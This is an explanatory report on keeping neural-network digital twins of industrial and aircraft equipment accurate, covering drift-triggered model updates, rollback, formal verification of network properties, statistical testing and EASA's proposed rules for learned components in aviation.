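The second experiment simulated directed energy deposition, a form of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal as a nozzle adds it to the part. The part was a hollow square with 40 mm sides, built in ten layers. A network predicted the temperature and depth of the pool of molten metal 50 steps ahead, and a controller set the laser power. The network had 796,594 parameters, and low-rank adaptation trained an additional 7,476.

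From step 2,000 to step 2,200, the researchers gradually changed the simulated material from stainless steel to a mixture containing 7.3% plain carbon steel. This time the system collected 300 samples for training and 50 for the test. They ran the print once with temperature as the only goal and once with limits on melt pool depth, which affects how porous the metal becomes.

| Measure | No update | Update at every step | Tested batch updates |
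|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature error, no depth limits | 56.5 K | 43.3 K | 34.7 K |
| R² against the target temperature, no depth limits | 0.906 | 0.858 | 0.916 |
| Steps above the maximum depth, with limits | 46% | 18% | 15.5% |

Here the batch procedure did better than step-by-step updating, the reverse of the result for the linear system. Updating at every step made the low-rank model unstable even before the material changed, and the temperature overshot at the start of new layers. This is probably because conditions within a layer differ from those at corners and between layers, so a model that keeps adjusting to the last few steps is wrong at the next transition. A model of a pump that switches between a few speeds may have the same problem.

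The depth result is weaker than it looks. The controller was designed to keep the risk of exceeding the maximum at or below 5% at each step, so 15.5% is about three times the intended figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no method fully restored the limits or the accuracy of the intervals. The gap between 15.5% and 18% is also small, given that it comes from one simulated print and violations tend to cluster.

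In the print without depth limits, the first alarm came 239 steps after the material began to change. A second followed at step 4,871, although the material had not changed again. The updated network had passed its test, but it had learned from data at one nozzle height and became inaccurate as the nozzle rose with the growing part. In the print with limits, the first alarm came about 300 steps after the material began to change, and the system raised three alarms and replaced the model three times in total.

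Each control step lasted 35.5 milliseconds, so the 350 samples took about 12 seconds to collect. Collecting the same number for the pump would take nearly two and a half days.

### Tyres and other slow assets

For assets that wear over years, even 100 labelled samples may be unavailable. Karkaria, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Twin Framework Utilizing Machine Learning for Robust Predictive Maintenance*, built a tyre twin with engineers from Michelin. Its network was trained on 2,506 tyre histories to predict how much life remains in the casing, the tyre's load-bearing structure. Because damage is rare and slow to appear, the researchers left the network unchanged and added a discrepancy term fitted to the gap between predicted and actual damage. Such a correction can be fitted with fewer cases than a network needs. The network's training values were themselves estimates from another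 model, so it is especially important to compare its predictions with real damage.

*AI-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Predictive Maintenance* describes a later tyre twin by an overlapping team. It combines drift detection with low-rank adaptation that accounts for the model's uncertainty. In simulation, tyres lasted nearly 50% longer than under conventional maintenance. That figure partly reflects better decisions about where to mount each tyre and when to service it, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed. According to Chen and colleagues, the study compared predictions before and after retraining but didn't test repeated updates in a running control loop.

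The benefit of updating a model can vary widely between pieces of equipment. TWIN-ADAPT is a continually updated twin that classifies faults in semiconductor laboratories. In tests with simulated drift, updating improved performance over a fixed model by 10% on a vacuum pump, to an average accuracy of 72%; by 76% on a lithography unit, to 69%; and by only 0.6% on a fume hood, to 97%. The lithography unit had the largest improvement of the three but the lowest accuracy, so a model that gains a great deal from an update may still be too inaccurate for its purpose.

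### What a passed test leaves open

The bootstrap test compares the idle model only with the live one, so an update can pass without being accurate enough for the twin's decisions. If wear has raised the pump's mean residual to 3 °C and an update lowers it to 2 °C, the update passes easily, even though 2 °C exceeds the 1.04 °C tolerance derived earlier. Engineers can add that tolerance as a second condition. Chen and colleagues also considered a stricter criterion, requiring the intervals to reach their stated coverage, but warn that it could need far more data or be impossible to meet in some conditions.

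Thirty readings are also weak evidence about rare conditions. The pump spends 2% of its time near 84 °C, so the chance that none of the 30 comes from there would be about 55% if the readings were independent, and it is higher because hot readings come in clusters. Even in a representative sample, a large new error near 84 °C can go unnoticed in the average loss.

Old records from hot days can help test the new network, although their measured temperatures may no longer be right for a worn bearing. Engineers can run the old and new networks on the recorded inputs and compare their predictions. If wear has added about 1 °C at ordinary temperatures but the new network predicts 3 °C less than the old one near 84 °C, they should find out why before the new network goes live.

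A faulty sensor can make a harmful update pass its tests. If the bearing thermometer begins to read 2 °C too low, a network retrained on its readings will predict them better than the old network does. It will also score better on fresh samples, because they come from the same thermometer. The twin would then let the bearing reach 87 °C while every figure showed 85 °C. A second thermometer or a technician with a probe can catch the error, but this check has to come before retraining.

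The test also covers only the network. With a new network, the controller chooses different speeds, which may take the pump into conditions that were in neither the training samples nor the 30 fresh ones. Chen and colleagues point out that testing control performance directly would require using the unproven model for control, while testing it in simulation relies on a simulator that may be wrong in the same way. They give no guarantee that the controlled system stays stable. They cite an earlier design that allows an update only if it meets a mathematical condition for stability, but engineers may not be able to find the function and controller that this condition requires for a particular plant.

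Other parts of the twin also depend on the network. Conformal intervals calibrated on the old network's errors don't apply to a new network, and a monitor that compares internal network values with their normal ranges needs new ranges. Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiments are a reason to retest even a monitor with its own sensor. The safest approach is to replay recorded sensor data through the complete chain, including the monitor and the fallback, each time before the network is replaced.

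### Rollback, version records and human review

An update that passes every test can still perform badly in use, so engineers need a way to return to an earlier version. Low-rank adaptation makes this easy, because each version consists of the same frozen network and its own small pair of matrices. Chen and colleagues' procedure has no rollback step, but they suggest keeping an archive of validated matrices for conditions that may return. For example, if a pump's worn bearing is replaced and the new one behaves as the original did, removing the correction for wear restores the right model at once. Thirty new readings, collected over five hours, would be enough to compare the two versions with the same test.

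To decide when to roll back, engineers can keep the old network running as an idle model and score both it and the new network on every reading for the first week. If the old network becomes reliably better, they return it to service. If both are poor, rolling back would only restore the error that caused the alarm, so the pump should run on its fallback.

Rollback works only if all the matching parts are restored together. A version record should link the network's weights to its alarm threshold, interval calibration and monitor settings. It should also state which readings trained and tested the version, what the test found, who approved it and when it was live. Without those dates, an investigator couldn't tell which network had made a wrong prediction. The record also helps with later training. Chen and colleagues note that data collected under decisions from several model versions can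 complicate further updates.

The rule of asking for a person after three failed tests is sensible, but three failures don't prove that an update is useless. In the pump example, with a true improvement of 0.20 °C and a correlation of 0.5, the test would reject the update about 60% of the time, so three equally good attempts would all fail in roughly one case in five. The reviewer should first check the sensors and the maintenance log, then compare the loss differences separately for each speed and temperature range. If the update is better in every range but the evidence is weak, another day of readings may be enough to decide. If it is better only at low speed, inspecting the pump may be more useful than retraining the network.

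## Proving properties of a trained network before it is installed

Thirty fresh readings can't show what an updated network would predict at a speed and water temperature that the pump did not reach during those five hours. Formal verification can cover some of these untested conditions. A program tries to prove mathematically that the finished network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has recorded. But the proof concerns the network's predictions and not the bearing itself, so its value depends heavily on which condition the engineers choose.

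### Properties and verdicts

A property consists of a set of inputs Ω and a condition on the outputs. For the pump, Ω could be every combination of speed and water temperature within the operational design domain, and the condition could be that the predicted temperature never exceeds 85 °C:

f(x) ≤ 85 for every x in Ω.

Other properties are local, meaning that they cover only the surroundings of one recorded input X. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives an example for surrogate models in which the inputs may vary by 5%. For a model with one output, the property is

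max over Z in Ω of max( f(Z) − u(X), l(X) − f(Z) ) ≤ 0,

where l(X) and u(X) are the lowest and highest acceptable outputs. The left side is the worst violation anywhere in the set, so the property holds if that number is zero or less.

The program proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample (an input that violates it), or leaves it undecided, usually because time ran out.

### Interval bounds by hand

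A simplified version of the pump's network has two inputs. The shaft speed u runs from 0 at 2,000 rpm to 1 at 3,000 rpm, and the water temperature w runs from 0 at 5 °C to 1 at 24 °C. Two hidden units replace negative values with zero, as in most modern networks:

h₁ = max(0, 2u + w)

h₂ = max(0, 2u − w)

The predicted bearing temperature is

T = 66 + 7h₁ − 3h₂.

Suppose engineers know that a healthy bearing stays below 85 °C in all these conditions, so a higher prediction would stop the pump for nothing. They want to prove that T never exceeds 85 °C. The simplest method passes the whole range of inputs through the network one layer at a time:

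1. 2u + w lies between 0 and 3, so h₁ does too.
2. 2u − w lies between −1 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. T is highest when h₁ is as large as possible and h₂ as small as possible, which gives 66 + 7 × 3 − 3 × 0 = 87 °C.

The bound of 87 °C is above the limit, but no input produces that prediction. h₁ reaches 3 only at full speed with the warmest water, where h₂ is 1, so the prediction is 84 °C. Interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same inputs. As a result, they cover every prediction the network can make but are often too loose to prove that it stays within the limit.

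One remedy is to split the set and bound each piece separately. Splitting the speed range at 2,500 rpm is enough to prove the property for the slower half. The bound for the faster half is still 87 °C, so the program splits that half again, and then splits the fastest piece once more.

| Speed (rpm) | h₁ at most | h₂ at least | Upper bound on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000–2,500 | 2 | 0 | 80 °C |
| 2,500–2,750 | 2.5 | 0 | 83.5 °C |
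| 2,750–2,875 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 83.75 °C |
| 2,875–3,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 84.75 °C |

All four bounds are below 85 °C and the pieces cover the whole set, which proves the property. If the limit had been 83 °C, no amount of splitting could have proved it, and the program would have returned 3,000 rpm and 24 °C as a counterexample.

Linear relaxation gives a tighter bound by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Here 2u + w is never negative, so h₁ equals 2u + w. And max(0, z) is never less than z, so h₂ is at least 2u − w. Therefore

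T ≤ 66 + 7(2u + w) − 3(2u − w) = 66 + 8u + 10w ≤ 84.

This proves the property without any splitting, and 84 °C is the true maximum. In general, if a unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number a and a positive number b, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),

for any α from 0 to 1. The program can adjust α in each unit to make the final bound as tight as possible.

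Larger networks usually need both methods. A program can also treat a hidden unit's positive and negative cases separately instead of splitting the inputs. Once the sign of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the bound is exact. However, 40 units of undetermined sign have more than a trillion combinations of signs. Good programs rule out most of these early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the number of cases in the worst case.

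### The bearing network in ForMuLA

The best-documented application to machine health comes from a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, which published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) in April 2023. The project's network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment for maintenance staff on the ground.

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the estimator as a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the length of its input. Collins Aerospace also submitted three such networks to an annual contest for verification programs. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The inputs are sensor measurements at successive times, and the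 output is a single estimate of remaining life.

| Property | Requirement | Size of the change tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | A small change in some readings changes the estimate only slightly | 2 to 16 inputs, by 5 to 40% |
| Monotonicity | A shift of the readings in one direction moves the estimate in the expected direction | Shifts of 5 to 20% |
| If-then | Readings within given ranges produce an estimate within an expected range | Ranges of several widths |

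The competition uses "robustness" for the first of these. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that in aviation, stability concerns small disturbances around the training data, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

Proving that the estimator is stable everywhere is too hard for hundreds of inputs at once, so Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global property with local ones around the points of a test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval bounds, with simulation. The first can prove a local property, and the second can find a counterexample if the property is false.

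The local proofs are weaker evidence than the global property would be. A violation could lie between two test points, and Kirov and colleagues leave calculating how much the reduction can miss to future work. In the competition's version of the stability property, at most 16 inputs change while at least 384 keep their recorded values. A drifting sensor would shift all its readings, which may number more than 16.

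### What the proofs contribute to approval

To check ordinary software for unintended behaviour, aviation authorities have developers record which parts of the code their tests run and explain any part that no requirement accounts for. Cofer points out that this method fails for neural networks because 100% coverage is too easy to reach. A network carries out much the same multiplications for every input, so a handful of tests can run all of its code and still reveal little about its behaviour.

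Formal proofs could fill that gap. EASA concludes that they can support several objectives in its machine-learning guidance, covering stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and that the bearing project produced concrete evidence of this. However, EASA recommends no particular method or tool in its summary and lists scalability as an unsolved problem. Cofer, who works for Collins Aerospace, goes further, calling formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance". His assessment is not neutral, since the same slide mentions positioning his company as a technology leader.

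Cofer expects that, for now, only simple networks can qualify for the most critical functions. These networks have a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, which rules out networks that process images. The pump's network, with its four inputs, would qualify as simple.

Some of the most useful results show that a network lacks a property it should have. Cofer describes how engineers used a verification program called Marabou to check a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. They found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, as intended, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the same program to check the local robustness of networks that would detect faults on board a satellite.

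### The tools in 2025 and 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Its organisers give each program a network, a property and a time limit. A program gets 10 points for a correct verdict, gets nothing for an undecided case, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven programs on 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next year's competition had 13 programs and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with splitting on graphics processors, won both years.

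The largest network in the 2026 verification problems was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Only 18 problems used it, and the easiest changed a single pixel, so it is a poor guide to what engineers can prove about a network of that size. The number of inputs that vary, and by how much, can matter more than the number of parameters. One long-standing test case is a network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Engineers should therefore be able to verify a pump network with 2,000 parameters and four inputs without difficulty.

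The Collins bearing networks are among the regular problems. Eleven of the 13 programs in 2026 were entered for them, and the 62 problems had a total time limit of six hours, an average of under six minutes each. That would be quick enough to repeat them all before every update of a twin.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. When two programs disagree in the competition, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other program finds the violation. Vibecheck, the second-placed program in 2026, beat several tools with many years of development behind them, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. That result is impressive, but a regulator would probably want more than a competition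 score before relying on its proofs.

Checking a result with a second program helps only if the two programs work differently. SuperSimple, for example, uses α,β-CROWN's library for computing bounds, so the two could share an error. Some programs report "proved" without a proof. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes an option based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

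Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one program could prove a property and another refute it, and both would be right. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the original limits exactly. If the output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, the program still earns its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival's proof. Engineers can avoid the issue for the pump by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 84.9 °C instead of 85 °C.

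Converting a trained network to lower-precision numbers so that it runs on a cheap controller produces a different network, and the proof has to cover the converted one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees from development still hold in operation.

### What a proof leaves out

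Because the simplified network has been proved never to predict more than 84 °C, it can never warn of a bearing above 85 °C. If the bearing wears, the network is useless as an alarm, even though the proof is still correct. A network that predicted 75 °C for every input would meet the temperature limit and be perfectly stable, and it would also be monotonic if the requirement is only that warmer water must never lower the prediction.

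Proofs also don't show whether the training data represent the asset. If engineers trained the network on data from a thermometer that read 2 °C too low, every proof about its outputs would still hold. A proof for water between 5 and 24 °C also doesn't apply at 30 °C. Cima and colleagues therefore treat data verification as a separate step, and call suitable input data during operation an essential prerequisite for performance guarantees. The guarantees thus depend on the input checks in the running twin, which reject inputs that no proof covers.

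Properties are more informative when there are reliable equations to check the network against. In another VNN-COMP problem set, researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory use networks that predict how generators should share the load on a power grid. They add a part to each network that calculates how badly the prediction violates physical and operating constraints, such as the power balance at each node and the limits on each line. The verification program must then prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. Such a proof checks the predictions against physics, but it still relies on the equations and the description of the grid being correct.

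Retraining, even by a low-rank update, changes the weights and so invalidates a proof. Suppose an update moves the weight of h₂ in the simplified network from −3 to −1.5 and changes nothing else. The highest prediction rises from 84 to 85.5 °C, so the property no longer holds. Engineers can run the verification again on the idle model before it goes live, which takes little computation for a small network. They also have to decide whether the old property is still the right one. If the bearing has worn and now reaches 86 °C, a network that satisfies the old limit is wrong.

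### Failure-free tests

Statistical testing compares predictions with what the asset really does, which a proof about the network's outputs can't do. Its drawback is the number of tests. If a twin fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough failure-free tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

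n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A failure might be a case where the twin lets the pump run and the bearing then exceeds 85 °C. With a correlation of 0.8 between successive residuals, a day's 144 readings carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time for one pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 19 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 months |
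| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 years |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 500 years |

A single failure raises the number of tests in the second row to about 4,740. A fleet of 50 similar pumps would reduce the time in the last row to about ten years, but only if all of them used the same network throughout. Strictly, the count restarts with every update. The figures also describe an average over the test conditions, so 2,995 successes in cool weather are weak evidence of how the network will perform in hot weather.

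Engineers can test a property of the network's outputs much faster, because they need no measurements. They run the network on random inputs, and even three million runs take little time. However, such tests can miss rare violations. The updated network with the weight of −1.5 exceeds 85 °C on only 0.13% of the input set, so 299 random tests would all succeed about two times in three. Engineers would then correctly conclude that violations make up less than 1% of the set. But the violations all occur above roughly 2,950 rpm with water above 22.9 °C, and the pump could run under those conditions for a whole summer afternoon. A verification program has to cover that region, however small it is.

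With very few inputs, dense testing can itself become a proof. Cofer lists this among the options for simple networks, along with using the network's gradient to limit how far the output can move between tested points. In the original simplified network, T changes by at most 14 °C per unit of u and 10 °C per unit of w. On a grid with steps of 0.01, every possible input is within 0.005 of a grid point in each direction, so its prediction differs from the one at that point by at most

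0.005 × 14 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.12 °C.

The highest prediction on the 10,201 grid points is 84 °C, so no input can give more than 84.12 °C. The pump's full network has four inputs, so the same grid has about 104 million points, which a computer can still check. A bearing network with 400 inputs would have about 10¹²⁰ combinations even with only two values per input, which is too many to check.

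## What aviation authorities require of learned components

Regulators require that any failure that would destroy a large airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Authorities therefore also rely on evidence of how developers built a system. Their established method for software doesn't work for a neural network's weights, so EASA, the European regulator, is developing a method called learning assurance. Most of its requirements are still guidance or proposals.

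### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

The main software standard in aviation, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires developers to link every requirement to the code that fulfils it. Suppose the cooling pump's software must show a warning when the bearing exceeds 85 °C. A reviewer can trace this requirement to the few lines of code that implement it, and back again.

A trained network has no such links. None of the 2,000 weights in the pump's network corresponds to a particular requirement, and training on different records would change most of them. The standard still suits the program that loads the weights and does the multiplications, because people wrote it from requirements. But that program would be just as correct if the weights came from a useless network.

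The requirements are also hard to write. In conventional development, engineers break each requirement for the aircraft into more detailed ones until a programmer can turn them into code. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that these detailed requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. Engineers train a network to predict a bearing's remaining life from its vibration because nobody can specify that relationship in such detail.

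The training data therefore serve much of the purpose that detailed requirements used to serve. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. EASA drew the same conclusion in a document quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021). The agency proposed to examine the data and the learning process, and said the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on operational data that the model has never seen.

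### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to detailed design, then back up through tests at each level. In a joint project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, extended the V to a W, with one dip for training the model and another for installing it. Cima and colleagues describe the stages, which apply as follows to a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft bearing.

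In the requirements stage, engineers state what the estimator must do and define its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which it may run, such as shaft speeds, loads and oil temperatures. Existing standards for aircraft systems cover this stage. It produces a reviewed set of requirements for judging the data later.

**Data management.** Developers collect, label and process separate datasets for training, validation and testing. They must show that the data cover the whole operational design domain (completeness) and that conditions occur in the data about as often as in service (representativeness).

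These two demands can conflict. Suppose hot take-offs make up 2% of flights, and the estimator makes a serious error on 10% of them and on 1% of other flights. A representative test set gives the correct overall error rate of 1.18% but contains few hot take-offs. A test set in which half the flights are hot take-offs measures the error on them much better, but gives an overall error rate of 5.5%. Developers need to report the error for each condition and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

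Tools for checking whether data are complete and representative are immature. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the report of a research project for EASA, identifies more than fifteen factors that affect these two properties. The researchers tested academic methods and commercial tools on tables of numbers and on images. None could isolate even some of the factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts, so the evidence from this stage is partly expert judgement. A method that works on one type of data may also fail on another, and tests on recorded speech gave no useful results. The report recommends using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, and then using the trained model's errors to find what is still missing.

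**Learning process management.** Before training, developers choose the performance measures, the candidate network designs, the rule for selecting among them, and the computers and software they will use. As evidence, they provide a plan written before the results were known. A poor performance measure can undermine every later step. One of the project's test cases, a system that finds dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, had a target of 95% accuracy. If only 3% of the images showed damage, a model that never reported any would be 97% accurate. The plan therefore also needs a limit on the share of damage the model misses.

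In the training stage, developers train and validate candidate models repeatedly until they find the best one. They also record how they arrived at it.

To verify a trained model, developers run the selected model on test data that played no part in training or selection. They report its performance, explain why it should hold on unseen data, and pass the failures they find to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test data needs careful control. If ten models all have a true error rate of 5% and make their errors independently, the best of the ten will on average show an error rate of only about 3% on 300 test cases, by luck.

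Some developers also compute a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model could perform on unseen data than on its training data. Galibert and colleagues found that, for some measures used for this purpose, models with better values generalise worse. They list misusing these bounds as a common pitfall.

**Implementation and verification on the target hardware.** The aircraft's computer usually differs from the one used for training, so developers may have to convert the network. They then measure its running time and memory use and recheck its accuracy. If the original estimator was within 50 hours of the true remaining life in every test case, and the converted one differs from it by at most 3 hours in those cases, the converted one is within 53 hours of the true life in each case.

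**Independent verification of data and learning** confirms that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements. It should reveal, for example, whether readings from the same bearing appear in both the training and the test data. This kind of mistake made intervals for simulated turbofan engines look better than they were. Finally, engineers test the complete system against the requirements from the first stage.

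### The 2025 proposal

The W ends when the system is ready for approval, but EASA wants to extend assurance into service. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data.

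EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2.

| Level | What the AI does | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts vibration records for an archive |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Estimates when the bearing will need replacing |
| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Slows the pump while an operator watches |
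| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement in real time | Runs the pump alone |

EASA treats the harm an error could do separately from the level, and proposes initial limits on how critical a function an AI system may perform.

The clearest restriction is on models that keep learning in operation. EASA says in a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that, at this stage, "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments." Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. The idle-model procedure tested on the metal-deposition process would break this rule in its automatic form, because it replaced the old network without human approval. The same retraining and tests could still be useful if engineers ran them on the ground and treated the new network as a proposed change.

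It is less clear how the restriction applies to a twin whose network is frozen but whose filter keeps re-estimating a friction coefficient. An applicant would be wise to settle this with EASA before designing the twin.

The proposal also requires developers to verify robustness. EASA says it addresses problems such as performance that varies over time and data from outside the approved conditions. Once a system is in service, its operator would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. EASA's summary gives no numerical thresholds. For the pump, the indicator could be the mean residual, with the 1.04 °C tolerance that follows from the 85 °C limit. For a remaining-life estimator, the operator would need a measurement that is available sooner than a bearing failure, such as the wear technicians measure on replaced bearings.

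### Which documents are binding

The proposal has no legal force yet. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on the agency's conference that September. A second notice, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to fields such as maintenance and air traffic control, but it had not appeared by September either.

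| Document | Kind | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | In use, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA special condition SC-AI-01 (April 2022) | Requirement for particular certification projects | Final |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Awaiting responses to comments |
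| Second notice on AI | Planned proposal | Still to come |
| FAA roadmap | Plan of work | Sets no requirements for applicants |

Issue 02 warns applicants that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper under its current roadmap. The proposal adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

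The special condition is the only document in the table that an applicant can be required to meet. Authorities use special conditions when a design has a novel feature that their normal specifications don't cover. EASA wrote *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) because applicants had proposed neural networks in recent certification projects, while the specifications for small aeroplanes lacked adequate provisions on explaining AI and assessing its ethics. Where the condition applies, the applicant must meet every applicable objective in the main chapter of the first concept paper, published in 2021, and plan development accordingly, although that guidance is otherwise voluntary.

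The UK Civil Aviation Authority has reproduced this text in its own consultation, but that does not make the condition a UK requirement. The cover page refers readers to UK law because the EU texts it links to may no longer match UK law.

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes between learned and learning AI. EASA's proposal goes further by excluding learning systems from certified environments for now. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to harmonise their approval of advanced technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight decks. The announcement sets no common criteria for neural networks.

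A shared technical standard may do more to bring the two systems together. A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, is working on one called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In March 2024, EASA described the standard as still in development and planned to use the group's progress to fill gaps in the guidance on how applicants can show compliance. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller from the consultation period, also lists the group among the agency's partners. Authorities would have to recognise the finished standard, which would not itself be law, as an acceptable way of meeting their rules, as they have done with DO-178C.

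### Objections from researchers, pilots and industry

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* objects that EASA's process depends heavily on a well-chosen operational design domain, but developers get little help in choosing one. It proposes a method for doing so. For a bearing estimator, separate limits on speed, load and oil temperature would miss dangerous combinations. In its summary of the 2025 proposal, EASA says that organisations must define the domain and match their data to it, but the summary doesn't explain how.

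The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It opposes rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical operations, and says systems whose inputs and reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for them. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

EASA agrees with much of this. It says that AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the training, alerts or means to intervene. But the two still disagree about authority. Level 2 by definition includes automatic decisions under human oversight, which the pilots' association wants to rule out. The 2025 proposal would allow them, though only for functions below the initial limit on criticality.

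Neural networks have difficulty fully meeting the pilots' demand for transparency. EASA sets a lower standard by asking for an explanation suited to the situation. For example, an engineer may need to know which vibration signal shortened a bearing's estimated life and whether the bearing was operating within the approved range. This information could help the engineer decide whether to inspect the bearing, even though it does not explain how all the network's weights produced the estimate.

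Manufacturers are probably most concerned about the effort needed to produce all this evidence. EASA acknowledges that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to choose AI based on explicit knowledge over learned models. If wear equations and a few rules predict a bearing's life almost as well as a network, they may be the better choice because engineers can trace them to requirements. For applicants who do use networks, EASA's answer is proportionality, which means the required effort should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) adds that the proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation".

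### Approvals to date

EASA's September 2026 paper names no learned component that the agency has certified for an aircraft. It describes aircrew assistance and predictive maintenance as uses that people are already exploring. The 2022 special condition shows that companies had applied for certification of systems that use neural networks, but not whether any had succeeded.

Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft is the best-documented candidate. Cima and colleagues describe the company's technology as on a path to certification and name the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne as its partners. Daedalean's staff co-wrote their report, which does not document an approval. There seems to be no public European precedent showing how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

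Approval of more independent systems may be far off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems, or of Level 3 systems that people can override, before 2035. He gives 2050 for systems that people cannot override. He advises training organisations to focus on Level 1 for now.

### A remaining-life estimator on the ground and in the air

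EASA and Collins Aerospace's joint project on formal proofs used a bearing estimator for ground maintenance staff. Such a tool never becomes part of the aircraft, so its requirements depend mainly on how the maintenance organisation uses its output. EASA suggests that a tool used by an authority-approved organisation may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

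Suppose technicians must replace a bearing in an aircraft's cooling pump after 4,000 flight hours, and a network in the pump's digital twin estimates the bearing's remaining life. In the least demanding use, the estimate can only bring the replacement forward. If it is too high, technicians still replace the bearing at 4,000 hours, and if it is too low, the airline discards a bearing that was still good. Little safety depends on the network, so the authority would probably ask for little evidence. This would change if inspectors began to skip other checks because the twin showed a healthy bearing. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much.

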